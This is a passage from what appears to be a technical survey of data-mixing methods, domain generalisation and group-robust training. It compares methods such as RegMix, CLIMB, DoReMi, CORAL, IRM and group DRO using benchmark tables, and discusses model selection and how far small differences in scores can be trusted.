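Web pages also differ in format. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, used a language model to label web pages with one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article. For comparison, they also formed 24 clusters from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of each page. For each division they ran RegMix with 512 small models, aiming for good results on two tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and HellaSwag (common sense). They then trained models with 1 billion parameters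 on 29 billion tokens:

| Division | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original proportions) | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Clusters | 31.8% | 59.4% | 53.2% |
| Topics | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Formats | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Topics and formats combined | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |

All the ways of dividing the data helped, and the averages for clusters, topics and formats are too close to rank. Combining topic and format worked best, probably because they capture different things. Even when Wettig and colleagues made 576 clusters, these mostly followed topic and carried little information about format, so a developer who relies on clustering alone may miss differences in format.

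The best proportions also depended on the test. Those for MMLU included much more science and technology, while those for HellaSwag included more pages about homes and hobbies.

Regrouping can help even without tuning the proportions. In *R&B*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the original categories of several instruction datasets with embedding clusters and trained models with 125 million parameters. On one dataset, sampling equally from the clusters instead of the original categories lowered the loss from 2.591 to 2.454. Adjusting the proportions during training lowered it further, to 2.381. On another dataset, equal sampling from the clusters was slightly better than the adjusted proportions (2.761 against 2.765), and the two tied on a set of mathematical reasoning examples. However, regrouping raised the loss of one earlier mixing method from 2.632 to 2.812.

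Ge and colleagues argue that the examples in a good domain should change the model's parameters in similar ways. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a domain by the average gradient it produces. Computing a gradient for every example takes a lot of computation, so Ge and colleagues cluster embeddings instead. On three of their four datasets, the compactness and separation of the clusters correlated with the final loss, so a developer may be able to choose the number of clusters without training a model for each option.

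### More domains need better experiments

Finer domains allow finer control, but they also make it harder to measure what each domain contributes. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, divided the same web text into 24 topics and into 288 combinations of topic and format. They compared RegMix, their own method and the regression from Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*. The table gives the accuracy of models with 1 billion parameters on ARC, a set of science questions, and on HellaSwag:

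| Method | ARC, 24 domains | ARC, 288 domains | HellaSwag, 24 domains | HellaSwag, 288 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 43.7% | 43.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| RegMix | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Olmix | 48.6% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| LinMix | 51.0% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 61.5% |

With 288 domains, RegMix and Olmix lost nearly all their advantage on ARC, probably because the small models trained on similar mixtures and so hardly differed. To avoid repeating documents, no domain could exceed about six times its original share, and a random mixture of 288 domains that differs much from the original is likely to break this limit for at least one domain. LinMix instead sets almost every domain to either zero or its limit, which makes each domain's effect easier to see, and then fits a linear regression.

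Chen and colleagues recommend at least three small models per domain, a rule they tested with up to 24 domains. Baniecki and colleagues trained 1,024 small models for the 288 domains, which satisfies this rule, so the number of models was probably not the problem. Each score in the table comes from a single large training run, but the gaps at 288 domains are large.

A poor regression can also lower accuracy. Baniecki and colleagues optimised the proportions for school mathematics problems in a test with 40 domains and models of 4 billion parameters. Accuracy was 21.4% with the original proportions, 13.5% with RegMix and 33.7% with LinMix.

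### Worst-case or average performance

RegMix, Olmix and LinMix all optimise performance on chosen tasks, whereas DoReMi minimises the worst excess loss over domains and uses no tasks. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, compared the two approaches. CLIMB groups text into about 20 embedding clusters and searches for good proportions in three rounds, each time training small models on the mixtures that look most promising. Diao and colleagues took a model with 1 billion parameters that had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and gave it another 40 billion tokens in the proportions that each method chose:

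| Method | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 57.9% |
| DoReMi | 59.2% |
| RegMix | 59.4% |
| CLIMB | 60.4% |

CLIMB's search used validation data from three of the six tasks. CLIMB beat DoReMi by 1.3 points on those three and by 1.2 on the others, so its lead does not seem to come only from fitting the tasks used in the search. The search took 112 small training runs, while DoReMi needs two.

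DoReMi and RegMix performed almost equally well in the comparison in *CLIMB*, so a worst-case objective like DoReMi's has no clear advantage when the aim is good average accuracy on known tasks. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, chose their data with Chen and colleagues' Olmix, which minimises the average loss over a set of tasks. Olmix also limits how often any text repeats. Because its regression's predictions are imperfect, it penalises proportions far from the original ones. DoReMi makes more sense when the tasks are unknown or when every domain has to improve. It lowered the loss in the worst domain of The Pile from 1.71 to 1.46, but the comparison in *CLIMB* did not measure the worst domain.

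A worst-case objective can also apply to tasks. *GRAPE* (2025) uses group DRO to favour the task whose loss is falling most slowly in relative terms. If one task's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.8 and another's from 2.0 to 1.98, the improvements are 5% and 1%, so the second task gets more weight. But slow progress can also mean that the model has already learned the task or cannot learn it, and extra weight would then not help.

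### Preference data

After training a language model on general text, developers usually train it on *preference data*, which are records of which of two answers a person preferred. The natural groups in these data are people with different preferences, but the data often do not record each person's group.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies group DRO to this problem. It shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose groups are sets of answers to the same prompt. The robust method builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the DPO loss is

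$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ is a setting. The robust version minimises the average of this loss in the worst group.

This helps if one group's preferences are merely rarer or harder to learn, but it cannot resolve a direct conflict. Suppose 80% of people always prefer answer A to answer B and 20% always prefer B. Let $p$ be the probability that the model implies for A winning:

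| Objective | Best $p$ | Loss for the majority | Loss for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Worst group | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Under the worst-group solution, the model treats the groups equally by learning nothing from either, so it keeps whatever relative preference it had before training. If the prompt included the user's group, the model could learn both preferences.

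Inferring the groups is ambiguous in the same way as inferring domains from pooled data. If A wins 80% of comparisons, two groups may disagree, or everyone may choose A 80% of the time. With one comparison per person, the data look the same in both cases, so worst-case training without groups treats them the same. With α = 0.2, it gives all its weight to the comparisons that B won.

An anonymous identifier for each person would help distinguish the two cases if each person judged several similar pairs. Two choices by the same person would always agree in the first case, but only 68% of the time in the second ($0.8^2+0.2^2$). These identifiers are therefore worth recording even when nobody can record the groups.

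### Invariance penalties for reward models

Many developers first train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the language model to score well. A reward model can learn shortcuts, such as preferring longer answers. In principle, IRM could discourage this if the strength of the shortcut varied between domains. Suppose the more accurate answer wins 75% of comparisons in two pools of annotators, while the longer answer wins 80% in one pool and 90% in the other. With these figures, which are the same as in Colored MNIST, a suitable IRM penalty would favour accuracy over length. CORAL would not help if both pools judged the same answers, because the feature covariances would be the same.

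IRM treats a genuine disagreement the same way as a shortcut. If both pools value politeness but one values it more, the penalty discourages the reward model from using politeness at all. Someone therefore has to decide which differences between people are biases to remove. Defining the domains by prompt source, with the same people judging each source, would make the penalty less likely to remove differences in values.

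## Tuning the methods and comparing them with ordinary training

Every method described so far has at least one setting that controls how far it departs from ordinary training. CORAL and IRM have a penalty weight λ, group DRO has its regularisation and its adjustment for group size, and Just Train Twice has a weight for the errors. Developers normally choose them by comparing accuracy on held-out data. But held-out data from the training domains contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so this comparison can favour a setting that leaves the shortcuts in place.

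### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, a software package for comparing domain generalisation methods under identical conditions, which offers three rules:

1. *Training-domain validation* holds out part of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
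2. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and tests each model on the domain it did not see. The settings with the best average then go into a final model trained on all the domains. This assumes that the training domains and the new one come from the same population of domains.
3. *Test-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. A developer who had such data could simply train on them, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this rule as a reference point and not as a valid way to compare methods. They allow one measurement per choice of settings, at the end of training.

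Colored MNIST shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose a developer has to choose between a classifier that follows the colour and one that follows the digit:

| Rule | Colour classifier | Digit classifier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | colour |
| Leave one domain out | 85% | 75% | colour |
| Test-domain validation | 10% | 75% | digit |

Leaving a domain out does not help here because colour predicts the label well in both training domains. If there were a third training domain where colour agreed with the label only 30% of the time, the colour classifier's average accuracy would fall to 67% and the second rule would select the digit classifier.

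The second rule also takes more computation. With five hospitals and 20 candidate settings, it needs 100 training runs before the final one, compared with 20 for the first rule. Each trial model is trained on only four hospitals, so the best λ for the trials may not be the best for all five. The problem is worse with two training domains, because each trial model is then trained on a single domain and IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

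### The DomainBed comparison

DomainBed's main experiment covered fourteen methods, including ERM, and seven image datasets. Two were versions of MNIST, one with colours and one with rotated digits. The others were PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues (under the name TerraIncognita) and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Each domain took its turn as the test domain. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which came to 58,000 models. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets:

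| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Under the first and third rules, no method beats ERM by more than one point, but CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points when one domain is left out. This contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conclusion that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. They found none of the improvements over ERM statistically significant, and they recommend either ERM or CORAL.

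Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9% under the first rule. Without DomainNet, IRM averages 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. Group DRO scored 33.3% on DomainNet. DomainBed uses whole domains as its groups, so this version of group DRO gives extra weight to the hardest image style rather than to the combinations of class and attribute on which a shortcut fails.

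On Colored MNIST, the choice of rule mattered more than the choice of method:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 36.8% | 61.1% |

These scores are averages over three test domains, so they are not comparable with the results in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper. When the domain with 10% colour agreement is used for training, colour agrees with the label at most half the time in the pooled data, so ERM learns the digit and scores about 75%. When that domain is used for testing, ERM learns the colour and scores about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to what every method achieved under the first rule. IRM's 10-point advantage appeared only when the test domain was used to choose the settings.

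### Choosing when to stop

The same problem affects the choice of *checkpoint*, the point during training at which a developer saves the final model. In Teterwak and colleagues' 2023 experiments with camera-trap images, accuracy at some new locations fell as training continued. They note that a developer could not have detected this without test data.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) measures the loss by comparing two checkpoints from the same training run, the one with the best accuracy on the training domains and the one with the best accuracy on the test domain. One network was 1.03 points below ERM with the first checkpoint and 2.80 points above it with the second. In combinations of three methods, the first checkpoint achieved about 53% of the available gain in one type of test and 26% in another. The available gain is probably overestimated,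 because the highest of many noisy measurements on the test domain is partly luck.

Training-domain validation is still common despite these problems. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new method on five of the DomainBed datasets.

### Group labels in the validation set

Some methods need no group labels for training but depend on them for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 24 points, to below that of ERM. The same change reversed the ranking of CVaR and ERM in Zhai and colleagues' experiments on CelebA.

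Labelling only the validation set still takes less work than labelling everything. In Waterbirds, the validation set has 1,199 images and the training set has 4,795. But a fair comparison has to give ERM the same validation labels. When Idrissi and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, ERM reached 85.5%.

*Worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, needs no attribute labels. It is useful when a model neglects a rare class, as it may on CivilComments, where balancing the classes works about as well as group DRO. But it can miss a shortcut that works equally well for every class. Take the classifier that uses only the background on Waterbirds, and compare it with one that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. On held-out data with the same mix of groups as the training set, they would score:

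| Measure | Background classifier | Bird classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |

The real Waterbirds validation set has a different mix, with each class split evenly between land and water backgrounds. The background classifier gets only half of it right, so even average accuracy is enough to rule it out. This makes tuning look easier than it would be in practice, because the makers of the dataset had to know the backgrounds to build such a validation set.

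### How much a few points mean

If a model has a true accuracy $p$ on a group and we measure it on $n$ examples, the standard error of the measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Examples | A group of this size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | each minority group in Delzer and Bender's small validation sets | 28.3 points |
| 56 | waterbirds on land, training set | 5.3 points |
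| 133 | waterbirds on land, validation set | 3.5 points |
| 642 | waterbirds on land, test set | 1.6 points |

With 56 examples, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% runs from about 70% to 90%, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better. If each model had its own sample of 56, the standard error of the difference would be 7.6 points.

Testing both models on the same examples usually reduces this error, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose one model is right on four examples that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens once. The difference is 3 of 56, or 5.4 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time.

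Even on the full Waterbirds test set, some differences reported in earlier sections are too small to rank the methods. Pezeshki and colleagues' 86.1% with inferred groups and 88.0% with recorded ones differ by about one standard error, treating the two measurements as independent. Sagawa and colleagues' 91.4% for group DRO and 88.0% for equal sampling differ by about two standard errors. These standard errors account only for variation from the choice of test images. Retraining a method with a different random seed adds variation that a developer can measure only by repeating the run.

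When groups are small, measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy numbers. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups and we measure each on 56 examples, the lowest of the four scores will average about 74%. Tuning pushes the score up, because it selects the highest of several noisy results. If 20 settings all give a true accuracy of 80% on a group with 56 validation examples, the best of them will score about 90% by luck, assuming the errors are independent. The score used to choose the settings is therefore not a fair estimate of how well the model will do.

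### Retraining only the last layer

*Last-layer retraining*, also known as deep feature reweighting, uses group labels on a small part of the data:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Take a labelled set, preferably one the network has not trained on, and draw the same number of examples from every group.
3. Freeze everything except the final layer, and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

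This works if the network has learned features of the object as well as the background, but its final layer gives the background too much weight. Izmailov and colleagues' results support this for Waterbirds, where retraining brought an ERM network to about the level of group DRO.

The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set can contain at most 532 images. Such images are much rarer in the training set, where they make up 1.2%. A developer would have to look through about 11,400 images with that mix to find 133, or about 2,600 if the class labels were already known, because only the waterbirds would need checking.

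Delzer and Bender tested last-layer retraining and group DRO with much less data. Four of their five tasks had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 and 2 images in each minority group. The tasks were to judge the brightness of a small square despite a misleading background, to recognise smiles despite a watermark, to recognise blond hair despite its link with gender, and to find cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals. In one version of each task the shortcut was right for 98% of both classes. In the other, only one class was skewed. The fifth task, classifying the growth stage of ovarian follicles, used a real dataset in which size was the shortcut. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with the true group labels:

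| Task | Classes skewed | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | both | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares | one | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiles | both | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles | one | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond hair | both | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Blond hair | one | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Cancer | both | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Cancer | one | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
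| Follicles | n/a | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

ERM averaged 22.3%, last-layer retraining 35.8% and group DRO 48.4%. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, although the method works better with held-out images. The network usually classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly before retraining, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On the follicles, the balanced set had 93 images per group and the network started with 81.6% accuracy on it, which left errors to learn from. Group DRO also started from the trained ERM network and may have had the same problem.

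The best method in the study averaged 63.4%. It generates altered images that change the model's prediction, gets the correct labels from a teacher and adds the model's mistakes to the training data. The teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, so this method had information that the others lacked.

The validation sets were too small for reliable tuning. On the squares with both classes skewed, ERM had 97.5% average validation accuracy and 1.8% worst-group test accuracy. Choosing models by their average accuracy over groups is better in principle, but each minority group has only two validation images. A model that is right half the time on the minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. Among 20 such models, there is a 72% chance that at least one does, if their errors are independent.

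Replacing the true group labels with labels from an automated tool produced erratic results. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the smile images with both classes skewed rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, although only 20% of the images the tool assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. On the cancer images with one class skewed, worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%. Delzer and Bender attribute unexpected improvements like the one on the smile images mainly to unreliable model selection.

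### WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and group DRO with ERM on WILDS. All three raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, and group DRO raised it the most. On the other nine datasets, none of the methods they tried clearly beat ERM. CORAL, IRM and group DRO all did worse than ERM on the code and molecule datasets, which have the most domains. The molecule dataset averages only four molecules per domain, so a penalty that compares domains mostly measures noise.

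A later extension of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets so that adaptation methods could use examples from new domains, but the methods had only limited success. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* lists both papers among the studies where ERM on pooled data did surprisingly well.

### A stronger version of ordinary training

DomainBed and WILDS both compare methods using networks and training procedures from around 2020. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, showed how much better ordinary training could do on five of the DomainBed datasets with the same ResNet-50 architecture. They added these changes one at a time:

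| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% |
| Average the network's parameters over the course of training | 66.0% |
| Train on the validation data as well | 66.5% |
| Train four times as long | 67.0% |
| Train the new final layer first, with the rest frozen | 67.3% |
| Use held-out data to set the length of training, then retrain on everything | 67.6% |
| Start from better pretrained weights | 68.9% |

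None of these changes involves comparing domains, although every training batch contains equal numbers of examples from each. CORAL scores 64.5% in the same comparison. With a form of parameter averaging, CORAL scores 67.3% and ERM scores 66.9%, so CORAL adds only 0.4 points.

The starting weights matter more than the choice between ERM and CORAL. With the rest of the procedure fixed, four sets of pretrained ResNet-50 weights gave averages from 62.3% to 68.4%. ImageNet accuracy predicted these averages poorly, because the weights with the lowest average scored 80.4% on ImageNet and those with the highest scored 79.0%.

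Teterwak and colleagues also improved results on satellite images from the WILDS collection. They used each of five world regions in turn as the test domain, and average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.1%.

### Tests with large pretrained models

Pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images may expose a model to a benchmark's test domain. Teterwak and colleagues drew 200 images from each dataset and searched for them in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions. They found near-exact copies of 8% of the sampled Office-Home images, 9% of the PACS images and 7.5% of the DomainNet images, but none for the camera traps, VLCS or the two WILDS datasets they checked.

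A later study, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided the test images by how well the pretrained model already understood them. They used a CLIP model and measured the similarity between each image's features and those of its label written as text. Images above a threshold counted as well aligned, and those below it as poorly aligned. They then fine-tuned the model on the training domains with different methods:

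| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Parameter averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse on average, and CORAL did not prevent this. The more successful methods keep the model close to its pretrained state. CLIPood, for example, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder during training.

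The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the camera-trap images, the model scored 33.2% without fine-tuning, 39.0% with ERM and 58.5% with CLIPood, but 92.4% when training included the test locations. Pretraining has therefore not solved the problem of new locations. The comparison used the settings each method's developers recommended, so CORAL might do better with a different λ. It did not include IRM or group DRO.

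*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed findings as motivation for a similar comparison of models that combine several types of input. No comparison described here tests IRM and group DRO with both modern pretraining and the training procedure of *ERM++*, so how they would rank under those conditions is an open question.

### Why ERM does so well

One explanation is that most benchmarks do not contain the kind of shift that the methods address. In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset where the domain probably changes the relation between image and label. In the others, a dog is labelled a dog in both photographs and sketches, and the difficulty is recognising it in an unfamiliar style. A penalty on features whose relation to the label varies does not teach a network what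 sketches look like. On Waterbirds and CelebA, where a known attribute is spuriously correlated with the label, group DRO's gains over ERM are far larger than the margin of error. Its success on CivilComments also fits this explanation.

Label noise is part of the same explanation. In Colored MNIST, the digit predicts the label less well than the colour does only because so many labels are wrong. When Creager and colleagues reduced the noise to below 10%, ERM did well on its own. In most image benchmarks the object nearly determines the label, so a shortcut improves prediction less. Real datasets do contain wrong labels, however. Teterwak and colleagues found so many among the images least similar to their labels that they discarded all such images, 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet. Those errors add noise to every comparison that uses the original datasets.

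Poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains that earlier papers reported. In DomainBed, replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, a larger gain than any method achieved over ERM. Baseline scores also vary between runs. On the five DomainBed datasets not made from MNIST, CORAL leads ERM by 1.3 points in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's figures. *ERM++* uses the same CORAL scores but a different ERM run, which reduces the lead to 0.3 points.

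Strong pretraining leaves less room for any method to improve results, because the network starts with features that already work in many styles. But pretraining is probably not the whole explanation, because CORAL, the only one of the three methods in the CLIP comparison, did no better than ERM even on the poorly aligned images.

The objectives also contribute to the poor results in some cases. If bad selection were the only problem, the methods should have beaten ERM when the test domain guided the choice of settings. With settings chosen this way, CORAL's average lead over ERM in DomainBed was 0.5 points, and IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM despite its gain on Colored MNIST. This agrees with theoretical work by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues showing that IRM can accept predictors that rely on spurious features. However, the search over 20 random settings may have missed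 some good ones.

The evidence is strongest for the first two explanations. Results on benchmarks built around changes of style are a poor guide to whether group DRO will help with a known shortcut, and older gains over a weak baseline are a poor guide to either kind of problem.

### Results that should raise doubts about a claimed gain

1. The new method's settings or checkpoint came from test-domain data, and the baseline's did not. On Colored MNIST, this alone can produce a gap of more than 15 points.

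2. A method "without group labels" has results only for settings chosen with a labelled validation set. Ask for the result with average accuracy as the criterion, and for ERM with the same validation labels.

3. The gain is less than about twice its standard error, or the paper does not give the size of the smallest test group or the variation between training runs.

4. The ERM score is lower than others have obtained with the same network. On Waterbirds, a baseline near 60% suggests weak tuning, as does an average well below 64% for a ResNet-50 on the five DomainBed datasets.

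5. The new method had better pretrained weights, longer training or parameter averaging, and ERM did not. In *ERM++*, these changes were worth about 5 points without any new objective.

6. One dataset accounts for the whole average gain, especially if it is Colored MNIST.

7. The gain remains after someone shuffles the domain labels at random. The method may still be useful, but it is not learning from differences between domains.

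8. The method infers domains or groups, and every test has the easier feature as the spurious one. Swapping the roles of digit and colour in Colored MNIST is a quick check.

9. The gain appears only on images that resemble the pretraining data, and disappears on medical, satellite or camera-trap images.

10. Average accuracy rises but the paper omits worst-group accuracy, or the reverse. A model can improve on one while getting much worse on the other.
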